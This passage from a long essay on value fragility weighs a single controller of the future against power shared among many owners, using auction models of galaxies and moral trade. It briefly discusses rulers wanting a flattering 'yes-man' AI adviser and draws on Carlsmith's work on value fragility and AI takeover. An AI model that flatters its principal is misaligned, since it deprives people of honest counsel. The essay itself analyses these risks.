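Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, because its defenders would still have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. The outcome depends on how the controller's measure of value differs from true value. Suppose the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, and the two follow a joint normal distribution. The top-ranked option will then be, on average, 90% as far above the typical option as the best one is, however many options the controller searches through. If the typical option is worth nothing, that is just enough for a near-best future. But if the measure is true value plus an error, and huge errors are much more common than huge true values, a hard enough search will select options with enormous errors and about average true value. Nobody knows which case better describes the differences between human values.

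The argument also assumes a controller who optimises extremely hard. Most people don't have one quantity they want to maximise. Many would stop at a world they found very good, or would refuse to treat others in certain ways to get a better one. Small differences in values would do much less damage under such a controller. But on a linear view, a near-best future requires extreme optimisation, so this controller would miss it too. Anyone who assumes that a good controller would optimise that hard needs a reason to think a bad one would not.

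Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. They wouldn't kill everyone and would make the future a nice place to live. This is compatible with the pessimistic result, because a very nice future can still be worth only 0.01.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that if the power of people with different values were a threat, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because each newcomer slightly reduces their share of power. Hardly anyone believes that, presumably because newcomers work, trade and live under laws, and none of them can rearrange the universe alone. People can live together partly because nobody has that much power, so what each would do with it is never tested.

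### Whether a controller would come to the right values

Many of Forethought's draft readers thought that even a dictator would probably do well given good conditions for reflection, and there are good arguments for this view. Many moral disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if somebody pointed them out. A superintelligent AI adviser could help with both. It could also simulate the controller reflecting for millions of years, billions of times over, from different starting points. And a controller might be rich enough to satisfy all their selfish wants. If they had even a weak wish to do good, they would then spend nearly all the rest on doing good.

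Forethought thinks these arguments have some force, but less than they seem to. Advice mainly helps people who want to take it, so a controller whose initial moral views are wrong needs to want to do good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do whatever is best, even if it isn't what they now believe is best. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes that is best. She has this motive only if she would switch to something else on learning that it was better. Forethought suspects that most people don't have much of this motive. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would spend the money on a stranger, and still buy the present. Explaining the arguments for better moral views might not help either, just as it would be hard to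 convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters.

Wealth may not make people generous, because some selfish desires have no limit. A controller could want more galaxies to collect, more shrines, or endless blissful copies of themselves. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% real return, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence about how someone who owned galaxies would behave, but it doesn't suggest that people become altruistic once they have all they need.

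Today's broad agreement on the value of health, wealth and freedom may not last once everyone has plenty of all three. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and even if their views are close now, they may end up far apart after much more of it.

Social pressure also keeps people's values similar. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a revelation while the US government was putting pressure on the church, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A dictator wouldn't be under this kind of pressure. Past moral progress also depended on mistreated groups that protested, went on strike and won people over. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do that, and a controller could even design digital servants who never complain.

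Forethought's main argument against convergence has two parts, one for moral realism and one for antirealism. If realism is true, a superintelligent adviser might well discover the correct moral view. But that view would probably strike most people as strange or even alien, and believing it might not be enough to make them act on it. According to *externalists*, a person can sincerely believe that something is wrong and feel no less inclined to do it, so a dictator could learn the truth and ignore it. *Internalists* think moral beliefs motivate people by their nature. On that theory, a dictator who suspects the truth is demanding has a reason not to learn it, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

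Convergence could fail in these ways under realism, but this doesn't show how often it would. A dictator who doesn't suspect that the answer will be unwelcome has no reason to avoid hearing it. Forethought was asking whether *most* people with power would converge, whereas a single controller's adviser would have to convince only one person. This makes success easier, but if the adviser fails, nobody else has the power to make up for it.

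If antirealism is true, the controller has to reach the same considered values as the person judging the future, from a different starting point. Forethought argues that ethics has too many free parameters for this to be likely. Even if both people became classical utilitarians, they would have to agree on what happiness is, what sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that no human has ever had. People who value more than wellbeing would have to agree on which other goods matter and exactly how to trade them off. The two people would also have to reflect in the same way, giving similar weight to their first intuitions and to simplicity, and being similarly willing to move away from their initial views.

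Suppose a controller has a 90% chance of settling each such question the way a given evaluator would. If the questions are independent, the chance that the two agree on all of them is 59% for five questions, 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty. Real people who agree on one question are more likely to agree on the next, and some disagreements would make the outcome only slightly worse. So the argument is persuasive on a linear view that makes a few experiences far better than all the others, but much less persuasive on an easygoing view.

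### Whether secure power makes people better

In 2026, two writers on the forum LessWrong debated what one person would do with permanent, secure power and an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI). Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, is cautiously optimistic. The other writer, who posts as cousin_it, expects terrible results. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month and revised their statements in response to each other, but they still disagreed at the end.

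Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and would act on this if their power were secure. Past rulers did terrible things largely because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed. A king who lost his throne might expect torture and death for himself and his family. Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo. One Soviet party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple his region's meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years.

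A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no need for anyone's labor and an adviser with no reason to lie. Making everyone richer than kings would cost the ruler almost nothing. Over decades or centuries, the ruler would hear criticism and could ask the AI whether the critics had a point. Herd expects most people in this position to become roughly utilitarian and to value individual freedom, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90–99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one, which would require an exceptionally sadistic or unempathetic ruler, at 1–10%. Even so, Herd would prefer not to build such an AI yet, and defends a single ruler only as less dangerous than letting many people own AI that can invent new weapons.

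According to cousin_it, how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much power they have over them. Leopold II was good to the Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labor, and that didn't protect them. A ruler with resources to spare might create new favorite creatures and discard most of the existing people, or might mean well and force an ideology on everyone. An honest adviser wouldn't help, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would want a yes-man AI too. A ruler surrounded by flattery, with no equals to argue back, would probably come to see other people as less important or less real.

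Herd replies that a superintelligence wouldn't flatter the ruler by accident, because the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. But Herd concedes that people tend to avoid those who raise emotionally difficult questions, and that this would lead some rulers to ask for flattery.

Another participant pointed out that a ruler might never ask for moral growth. Herd seems to assume that the ruler always has some small chance of asking the AI for help in becoming wiser, and so will eventually ask. But the ruler might first ask for something that rules this out, such as a strange change to their own mind. If the daily chances of these two requests are a and b, both small, the request for wisdom comes first with probability a/(a + b), however long the ruler lives. If b is nine times as large as a, that probability is 10%. The same participant imagines a three-year-old ruler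 who gets everything they ask for and never faces a difficulty they didn't request. It's hard to be confident that this child would grow into a wise adult.

Herd answers that rulers wouldn't need to change their values. They would only have to care slightly more about people's wellbeing than about making them suffer, and tell the AI to make life better. This reasonably defends the claim that most rulers would produce decent futures, but it no longer supports the hope for near-best futures, which depended on rulers reflecting.

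Herd calls a future good if the people living in it and many of the most thoughtful people alive today would approve of it. Common-sense utopia would surely qualify, although it is worth almost nothing on a linear view. Herd recognises this, and writes that devoting only part of the future's resources to widely shared goods "might be a moral tragedy compared to best outcomes". Herd's 90–99% is therefore not an estimate of how often a single controller would hit a narrow target.

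If good futures are worth so little, the horrible ones count for more. Suppose a horrible future is as bad as a best feasible one is good, and so is worth −1. If the chance of a horrible future is 10%, the other futures must be worth more than about 0.11 on average for the whole prospect to be better than extinction. If the chance is 1%, they need to average only more than about 0.01.

Neither side has much evidence. Most of cousin_it's examples are of people who gained something, such as rubber or land, from their cruelty, so they can't show what rulers do when cruelty gains them nothing. Herd's theory is about a kind of security that no ruler has ever had, and Herd admits having spent limited time on the subject. One reader called the essay wishful thinking, arguing that someone who hurts others whenever it brings a little profit or pleasure is a bad person, whatever their incentives. Herd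 responded that profit would no longer matter and that ordinary empathy would be enough for a good future on average. Even if profit no longer mattered, pleasure, status and ideology would remain as motives for cruelty.

Whoever ends up with all the power will probably have won a struggle for it, which also makes a bad controller more likely. Herd thinks that less than 1% of people are sadistic toward most others, but accepts that they are overrepresented in positions of power and that competition makes people worse. If 1% of people were sadistic in this way and each was ten times as likely as anyone else to take control, the chance of a sadistic controller would be about 9%, near the top of Herd's range. Herd also notes that people gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative, but that probably matters more in an election than in a coup.

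### How common the right values are

Forethought multiplied three guesses to get a rough estimate of how many people alive today would pursue the correct values if they had power.

| Condition | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Is committed enough to doing good to spend most of their resources on it | 0.1% | 50% |
| Would reflect in the right way, given that commitment | 10% | 50% |
| Starts from the right moral intuitions, given both of the above | 1% | 100% |
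| All three | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4 |

No survey or experiment supports these figures, and most of the uncertainty comes from the guesses about commitment and starting intuitions. The guess about intuitions is largely a guess about how often people with different starting points converge on the right values. A figure of 100% means that everyone who is committed and reflects well reaches those values wherever they start, while 1% means that nearly all of them reach different ones.

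If the three guesses are independent and each is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a randomly chosen controller has about a 0.4% chance, or 1 in 230, of hitting the target. This is higher than the final range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 2,000, because the chance is an average over the whole range and the high values raise it.

In the earlier example, a controller needed about a 26% chance of success to match pluralistic control, slightly more than the highest estimate of 1 in 4. With a 1 in 230 chance, the controller's expected value is only about 0.054, against 0.3 for pluralistic control. This comparison favors pluralistic control by keeping its value at 0.3, even though a future under shared power might also be worth much less if hardly anyone had the right values.

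Supporters of single control need not choose the controller at random, but to raise the chance from 1 in 230 to 26%, they would have to choose about sixty times better than chance and then make sure that this person takes power ahead of everyone else who wants it. Forethought also warns that many of the ways power could become concentrated tend to favor the wrong people.

### From fragile value to seeking power

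Anyone could argue that they should seek power for themselves because value is fragile, and each person would be arguing for a different ruler. Forethought's case against this inference starts from three scenarios that might hold under good conditions for reflection. In the first, beings with different preferences hardly converge at all. In the second, humans generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AI systems. In the third, a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AI systems all converge.

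Forethought finds it less plausible that only one group would converge than either of the alternatives, although many people believe that only humans would, or only people of their own nation, religion or moral outlook. If the target is very narrow, the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead them all to it. Something about the world would have to draw them there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view than for any other, or a tendency for people who have a good experience to believe that it was good. But this should draw in many aliens and AI systems as well. People who would trust a single controller from their own group are therefore relying on the less plausible scenario.

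If there is almost no convergence, seeking power does make sense, but most people wouldn't gain much. If total control is worth 1, someone who starts with a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold gains just under 0.0000001.

Now suppose there is broad convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1 to expected value, which is also 0.000001. Raising the average value of surviving futures by 0.000001 adds 0.8 × 0.000001, which is nearly as much. Forethought thinks that someone who devotes their life to either goal can do better than this.

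The comparison also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks no convergence is a hundred times as likely as broad convergence would have to achieve a hundred times as much under broad convergence to compensate, for instance by raising the chance of survival by one in a thousand.

The numbers are also different for a person with a real chance of taking control. If there is no convergence, a one-in-a-thousand chance of total control is worth about 0.001 to them. To gain as much under broad convergence, they would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. The head of a government or a leading AI company might be able to raise it that much, since influence helps with reducing risks as well as seizing power. An attempt to take over could also start a conflict that lowers the chance of survival by more than one percentage point.

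MacAskill gives a second reason to focus on broad convergence, which Forethought describes as much more debatable. If there were no convergence, MacAskill would expect to end up with values closer to ordinary common sense, and so to care less about what happens to distant galaxies. Less would then be at stake in the one scenario that favors seeking power. This argument doesn't apply to someone who would still want to fill the universe with their favorite kind of experience even if nobody else came to agree that it was best.

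## What dividing resources does to the value achieved

Most reasons to doubt that a random controller would use space well apply equally to each member of a group that shares power. If only one person in 230 has the right values, a thousand owners chosen in the same way will include about four who do, and the rest could waste their galaxies as completely as a dictator with the wrong values would. So it isn't obvious that dividing resources helps, even if a dictator would be very likely to use them badly. Trade could change this, but the simplest case to start with is one where owners each do what they like with their own share.

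### The same average with less variation

On a linear view, the value of a future is the sum of the values of its regions. Suppose N owners hold equal shares of all resources and use everything they own. Each has the right values with probability p. Owners with the right values put their share to the best possible use, and everyone else's share is worth nothing. If K owners have the right values, the future achieves K/N of the best possible value. On average K is Np, so the expected fraction is p. It is also p when a single randomly chosen owner controls everything, since N is then 1.

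If the owners' values are independent, dividing the resources among N owners reduces the variance of the outcome to p(1 − p)/N, where p is each owner's chance of having the right values. On the most optimistic estimate, p = 1/4, a single controller has a 25% chance of producing a best feasible future and otherwise achieves nothing. With ten owners, a near-best future requires at least nine to have the right values, and the probability of that is about 3 in 100,000. With a hundred owners, the future is nearly always worth between 0.15 and 0.35. The expected value is 0.25 in all three cases. Division therefore almost rules out a near-best future without lowering the expected value, and some evaluators will prefer the lower variance.

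This pattern has exceptions. Two owners have only a 6% chance of a near-best future but a 44% chance of a mostly-great one, for which only one of them needs the right values. And if p were comfortably above 0.9, perhaps because nearly everyone converges on the right values after reflection, dividing resources among many owners would make a near-best future almost certain.

The expected values stay equal when some assumptions are relaxed. If the other owners' shares are worth m on average instead of nothing, both arrangements have an expected value of p + (1 − p)m. The shares can be unequal, as long as their size is unrelated to their owners' values. The owners' values needn't be independent either. If all ten owners have the same values, the expected value is unchanged, although the results vary as much as a single controller's.

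The equality depends on how people come to hold power. On a linear view, division lowers expected value only if whoever would end up in sole control is more likely to have the right values than the average owner. This could be true of a ruler whom a wise committee picked after long study, but it is much harder to believe of someone who won a struggle for power. Division can also select owners badly. Forethought points out that if the first to arrive can keep what they find, most of space may go to the few people most willing and able to grab it. If people with the right values are rare and end up with half as much each as everyone else, division achieves only about half of p.

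Whether value adds up across regions also matters. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that it does so only on linear views, but other views may behave like linear ones in practice. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues that, under certain circumstances, a wide range of theories on which value doesn't simply add up have the same implications as some theory on which it does.

If they don't, and each further galaxy of good things adds less value than the last, dividing resources among many owners has a higher expected value than giving them all to one owner chosen at random. Suppose the value of the future is the square root of the share of resources that people use well, and that one owner in a hundred has the right values. A single owner has a 1% chance of achieving a value of 1, so the expected value is 0.01. A very large number of owners would use about 1% of resources well, for a value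 of about 0.1.

The saturation view has some of this curvature, although *The Saturation View some responses* points out that two blissful clones are still much better than one. On this view, an owner who creates a kind of good life that exists nowhere else may add more value than one who fills another galaxy with a kind that is already common.

### When most owners don't want distant galaxies

If every owner uses everything they own, a person with the right values who shares power equally with 9,999 others gets one ten-thousandth of the universe. But they might get far more, because few people today care much what happens in a galaxy billions of light years away, and an owner who doesn't care would presumably sell it cheaply to someone who does.

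In the model of auctioned galaxies, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, nearly everyone is *easygoing* in this way and would be happy with something like a common-sense utopia across the Milky Way. The few who bid for the other galaxies are either *altruists*, who have the right values, or *rivals*, who might want space left untouched, filled with copies of themselves, or filled with minds that flourish in some other sense. With B altruists and R rivals, the future is worth B/(B + R).

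Let each powerholder be an altruist with probability p, a rival with probability q, and otherwise easygoing. The chance that all N are easygoing is (1 − p − q)^N, and in that case nobody uses the distant galaxies and the future is worth roughly nothing. If there is at least one altruist or rival, each of them is an altruist with probability p/(p + q). That is therefore the share of distant resources that altruists can expect, however many bidders there are. The expected value of the future is the product of this share and the chance that somebody bids:

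[p/(p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If altruists and rivals each make up one person in 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value | Chance of a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.04% |

At first, each additional powerholder adds another chance of including an altruist, who will probably face no rivals and get nearly everything. The chance of a near-best future peaks at about 25%, with roughly 7,000 powerholders. This is 2,500 times the chance with a single controller chosen at random, so sharing power makes the best outcomes much more likely. With more powerholders than that, rivals are increasingly likely to be present, and near-best futures become rare again.

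The expected value is p with a single controller and p/(p + q) with many powerholders, so sharing power multiplies it by 1/(p + q), which is 5,000 in this example. The whole gain comes from resources that easygoing people would have left alone, so if nobody is easygoing (p + q = 1), sharing power doesn't change the expected value, as in the simpler calculation.

This points to one way the model is unfair to a single controller. A random controller is easygoing 99.98% of the time, and the model assumes that the distant galaxies then go to waste. But a dictator with no use for them could let other people have them. If the dictator auctioned them to everyone alive, the future would be worth about 0.5, the same as under shared power. A dictator might refuse, for fear that the buyers would become powerful enough to be a threat. Still, the model's case against a single controller depends on altruists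 being kept from resources that nobody else wants.

How many powerholders are enough depends on p and q, which nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude. When Forethought averages over a wide range of possible rates, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same expected value. This is because a group of 10,000 will probably include an altruist if the rate is one in 5,000 but not if it is one in 50,000, while a group of 100,000 probably will in both cases. These gains continue up to about 100,000 or a million powerholders, provided that rivals are not vastly more or less common than altruists. Forethought thinks the two rates are plausibly similar, because both groups care about remote places and times. Forethought argues that these numbers make it especially important to prevent a small group from seizing power with AI's help, compared with preventing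 more diffuse trends such as rising wealth inequality.

The model draws powerholders at random and treats their values as independent. In the simpler calculation, correlated values affected only the variance, but here they also lower the expected value. If 1,000 powerholders belong to ten factions of 100, and everyone within each faction has the same values, the result is the same as with ten powerholders, and the expected value falls from 0.09 to 0.001. Small groups that seize power together are likely to have values this uniform.

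Powerholders could also influence one another's values, which might raise or lower p. Forethought suggests that some would champion a rare moral view, using AI labor to develop it and persuade others. If the view contained an insight that most people had missed, a single convert could matter a great deal. But this would require powerholders to keep talking to each other. Those who retreated to their own galaxies with flattering AI systems would learn little from one another.

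The assumption that rivals are rare matters most. If rivals make up a tenth of all powerholders and altruists are still one in 10,000, the expected value can't rise above about 0.001. That is ten times what a random controller would achieve, but still small. Forethought admits that easygoing people may not stay that way. They might want more after reflection, look for new uses for resources once their ordinary wants are met, or find ways to benefit personally from enormous amounts of matter and energy. The unlimited selfish desires that make a rich dictator less likely to be generous would also turn easygoing powerholders into rivals. In a world full of rivals, the main hope in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is deals to fund goods that many people value a little.

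The formula also assumes that altruists and rivals are equally rich on average. If the two groups were equally common but each rival could spend nine times as much as each altruist, altruists would get a tenth of the distant resources instead of half. This is a real possibility if altruists spend their money early to do good while rivals save theirs for the auction.

### Choices that bind everyone

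Each owner can decide independently how many people live around their stars, what kinds of minds to create, how much variety there is, and whether to use the available energy quickly or make it last. An owner who chooses badly wastes only their own share.

People have to make some other choices once for everyone. Before anyone can own a galaxy, there has to be a rule for who gets it, and Forethought expects the first wave of settlement to claim essentially all the resources that will ever be available. Giving everyone an equal share with little scope for trade would leave many galaxies with people who have no use for them. A general ban on some technology or experience applies everywhere, and so does a decision to leave the cosmos unsettled. Acting before anyone has reflected properly also affects everyone if that generation's values then become permanent.

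Many choices could fall into either category. A treaty could let each region's owner decide how to treat digital beings, but people who regard owning such beings as slavery won't find it more acceptable in another galaxy. If digital beings can vote in common institutions, their rights also affect everybody. Equality between regions is even harder to leave to individual owners. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may object to a future in which some regions contain short biological lives and others contain extremely long and wonderful digital ones, even if everyone is happy with their own region's way of life.

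Suppose that five choices bind everyone, that powerholders settle each by compromise, and that the future's value is the product of the five choices' scores, where 1 is the best possible. If every compromise scores 0.7, the future can be worth at most 0.7⁵, or 0.17. If every compromise scores 0.9, the limit is 0.59. A near-best future would require each to score about 0.98. These limits apply even if every owner uses their own share perfectly, because a mistake in a common rule lowers the value of every region.

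If resources are divided, people with the right answers can apply them to their own share. Suppose two equal camps disagree about five choices and only one camp is right. Letting each decide for its own half gives a future worth 0.5, and a single compromise for everybody does better only if it scores at least 0.87 on every choice. With ten equal camps, of which one is right, division gives 0.1, and a compromise needs to score only 0.63 on each choice. A single compromise is therefore more attractive when there are many camps and each is wrong in a different way.

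Compromise can be much worse than either division or a random controller when the same people tend to be right about everything. Suppose one person in four would score 1 on all five choices and everyone else would score 0. A random controller and division among many owners both have an expected value of 0.25. A compromise that scores the average of 0.25 on each choice is worth 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. This disadvantage disappears if people's scores on different choices are unrelated. If those scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random controller has an expected value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, the same as a compromise that scores 0.5 on each choice.

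Fragility therefore harms pluralistic control mainly where one compromise binds everyone. The amount of harm depends partly on the kind of compromise. When a group must decide how heavily to discount the future, and some people discount too much and others too little, the average may be better than almost anyone's own answer. But if they disagree about whether digital beings are conscious or mere tools, a policy halfway between the two may be wrong whichever is true. Averaging also can't remove a convenient prejudice that everyone in charge shares.

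The number of shared choices also matters. A hundred shared rules that each scored 0.9 would leave less than a thirty-thousandth of the possible value. But it is hard to think of a hundred separate questions that must have the same answer everywhere. If most factors can vary by region, only the few that can't will limit what the best owners achieve.

In the model of auctioned galaxies, sharing power would have a much higher expected value than a random controller, even with fairly poor compromises. With many powerholders and a limit of 0.17 from the common rules, the expected value falls from 0.5 to about 0.08, still more than 800 times the 0.0001 expected under a random controller. The five compromises would have to score about 0.18 each to eliminate this advantage. But a ban on whatever the altruists most wanted to build could easily eliminate it, because nearly everyone in this model is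 easygoing and would have no strong reason to object.

On low-limit moral views that count bad things separately, a single terrible star system is enough to spoil the future. Suppose each owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating something terrible. A single controller would avoid this 99.9% of the time, but the chance that 10,000 independent owners would all avoid it is only about 1 in 22,000. Dividing resources without a binding shared prohibition would then have far lower expected value than single control, and would be a serious mistake.

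### When nobody has the right values

The altruists in the model have exactly the right values. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith asks what happens if no powerholder has them. *Multipolar value fragility* is the claim that if many agents optimise the future intensely, and each has values at least slightly different from a given person's, the result will be worth very little by that person's standards. Carlsmith says people often find this less plausible than the same claim about a single agent, but he hasn't found a very strong argument for treating the two cases differently.

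Simple arithmetic supports Carlsmith's doubts. If powerholders divide the universe and each optimises their own part, then on a linear view the expected value is the average of what their values would produce. It would be the same if one of them, chosen at random, controlled everything. If each set of wrong values leads to something almost worthless, having many of them doesn't help. Sharing power can improve on this only if it changes what people do, or at least what they value.

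Dividing resources might make their owners optimise less hard. If rivals and institutions keep everyone to 90% of what they could have achieved, nobody may reach the extremes at which similar values favour very different outcomes. Carlsmith can't think of a compelling example, and points out that people always choose the best option available to them, whether or not others limit their options. An owner limited in this way might build the same worthless things, but fewer of them.

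Sophisticated agents might instead bargain to a single combined set of values and act on it. Some simple models predict this, but Carlsmith thinks it would take real evidence to show that actual powerholders would do so. If they did, having many of them would offer little protection, because the combined values would also differ slightly from the right ones.

In a reply to the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt offers several reasons for more optimism. A mind acting alone on mistaken values has nobody to correct it, whereas a group may notice something one mind would have overlooked. People who live among others are also under pressure to be considerate, because their neighbors want them to be and reward them for it. On this account value is only somewhat fragile, so having more attempts at getting it right helps.

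These are good reasons to expect better results from a society than from a dictator, but they apply least to owners who have divided up space and now live independently. Someone with a loyal AI workforce and their own galaxy doesn't need their neighbors' approval. Any improvement would have to happen before the division, while people still depend on one another, or under rules that still bind them afterwards.

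The powerholders might also care about what other people want for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks some human values plausibly include this kind of niceness. If so, even people with no power could get some of what they want. A small concession would be enough for someone with modest wants, but it is worth very little to anyone who wants most of the universe.

Matthew Barnett, in another reply, compares one selfish person with the rest of humanity. The others have vastly more power and quite different values, and could easily kill this person and take everything they own. Laws, moral norms and ordinary respect usually prevent that, so the selfish person can live a decent life. Barnett hopes that people could live alongside much more powerful AI systems on similar terms. This changes Carlsmith's question, because the selfish person keeps a small share of power, so one powerholder does have the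 right values by that person's standards. Such an arrangement also satisfies some values much better than others. With ten billion people and about 20 billion galaxies within reach, an equal share would be two galaxies each. That is enough to satisfy almost any ordinary wish, but if value grows in proportion to resources, it is one ten-billionth of the value available.

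## Whether trade among powerholders recovers the upside

People who start with equal shares of the universe can trade what they have. In the model of auctioned galaxies, people with no use for distant space already sell it cheaply to those who want it. Other kinds of exchange could help even when nobody wants to sell, though bargaining also gives people new ways to hurt one another.

### Trading on moral differences

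A *moral trade* is an exchange that each side accepts because it makes the world better by that side's own moral view. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants farmed animals to suffer less. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. He doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty.

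Paul gives up a small convenience, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about deeply. Victoria cares about poverty too, and used to give about $100 a year, but she wouldn't have given 1% of her income for that alone. She accepts the deal because it roughly doubles what she achieves for animals. Both think the deal makes the world better, and neither had to change the other's mind.

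People with opposing goals can still gain from trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would largely cancel out, so both might prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can work even if the donations don't cancel exactly. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the two donations together the same as $500 to their own side. Both should then make the deal if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

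Ord's definition is slightly broader and covers any trade that differences in moral views make possible. It would include Victoria paying strangers to stop eating meat, even though only she would be acting for moral reasons. Like those strangers, easygoing owners who sell distant galaxies for money are not acting for moral reasons.

According to Ord, the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and she can't know whether he would have given up meat anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and deals very easy to find and negotiate. Such contracts would stop people from breaking their promises, but Victoria still wouldn't know whether Paul would have given up meat without one. Someone who wants payment has a reason to hide that they would have done it for free.

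### The Milky Way and the other galaxies

In Forethought's main example, most people think a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians settle every other galaxy within reach. The majority gives up only galaxies it had little use for, and the utilitarians give up one galaxy in about 20 billion, so each side thinks the result is very close to the best possible future.

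The utilitarians could get this even as a small minority. Suppose they are 1% of the population and everyone starts with an equal claim on every galaxy. They can offer their 1% of the Milky Way in return for the majority's 99% of every other galaxy, and people who care only about the Milky Way will gain by accepting. The majority might still hold out for more. How the two sides divide the gains depends on how they bargain, and Ord notes that the bargaining could waste a considerable part of those gains.

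Groups can also base such deals on differences other than distance. Some may want habitable planets, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Groups may also differ in whether they want benefits for people alive now or don't mind waiting, and in whether they accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy or prefer a safer claim closer to home. Forethought expects most of this bargaining to happen before anyone has travelled far, so people would mostly trade claims on resources that nobody can reach yet.

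The timing of a trade also matters. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Moorhouse (2026) considers agreements that people might make before artificial general intelligence (AGI) transforms the world. Some of them benefit both sides only if made while the future is uncertain, just as a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes.

Contests for power have a similar structure. Suppose two groups each have an even chance of winning total control. On a linear view, half the universe for certain is worth as much as that gamble, and more if the fight would destroy anything. On a view that common-sense utopia nearly satisfies, half the universe is worth almost twice as much as the gamble. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that rivals with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for total control. But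 a group that has already won has no reason to offer such a deal.

People may also be easier to satisfy early on. Someone who would gladly give up distant galaxies for a comfortable life today may want both once they can live comfortably without giving anything up.

### When two groups want the same galaxies

Splitting space by location doesn't help two groups that both want all of it. They may still gain if their values are *resource-compatible*, meaning that the same resources can largely satisfy both at once. Forethought's example is a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. They could fill the whole universe with beings who are both very blissful and very wise, instead of filling half each. Forethought calls this compromise a *hybrid good*.

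Suppose two groups each own half of all resources and value resources linearly. Without trade, each achieves half of the most it could have achieved with all of them. Let h be the value of the hybrid society by each group's standards, as a fraction of the value of that group's favorite use of the same resources. If they build the hybrid everywhere, each group achieves a fraction h of that maximum. Both gain if h is above 0.5, and the future is near-best by both standards if h is at least 0.9. Since h can't exceed 1, the hybrid can at most double what each group would have had without trade.

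Whether h is that high depends on how exact each group's wishes are. If the most efficient way to produce bliss is one particular arrangement of matter, making room for wisdom might reduce the bliss by 60%. Then h is only 0.4 for the hedonists, who would do better to keep their half. Forethought therefore expects little from trade between two groups with linear views when each wants one exact use of resources. Anyone who thinks a few uses of resources are far better than all others has reason to doubt that a compromise between two of them would be worth much.

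Similar values can even make trade harder. For example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, and nothing they could build would honor both. Claudia cares most about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, even though her values seem much closer to Bob's.

A small minority also has little to offer. If people with the right values own 1% of all resources, the most they can give everyone else is that 1%. Others with linear values will therefore accept only changes to their plans that reduce what they could achieve by up to about 1%. Such changes might still do a lot of good. If hardly anyone cares about digital beings but treating them well takes few resources, the few who do care could trade some of their own resources to give them much better lives. But a small minority couldn't offer enough to get someone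 to switch a galaxy from their favorite use to the best one, except in a small part of it.

Forethought roughly guesses that people with the right values would be about ten times as common among those with linear preferences of any kind as in the general population. If they are one in 10,000 people overall, they would be one in 1,000 of the serious bidders for distant galaxies. If those bidders buy out everyone else, the value of the future rises from 0.0001 to about 0.001. That is a big improvement, but far below the 0.5 that the auction model gives when rivals are as rare as altruists. Under a single controller with the wrong values, people with the right values would have nothing to trade.

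### Paying together for shared goods

Trade looks more promising if people with different private projects also share a weak preference for something. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who wants it benefits by their own standards, whoever pays. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did. The paper applies the idea to the ownership of galaxies.

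Suppose N people have equal resources, and each has the utility function

u = x + m·y

Here x is what the person spends on their own projects, such as copies of themselves, and y is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The number m is how much the person values a unit spent on the shared good compared with one spent on their own projects. Nobody values anyone else's projects.

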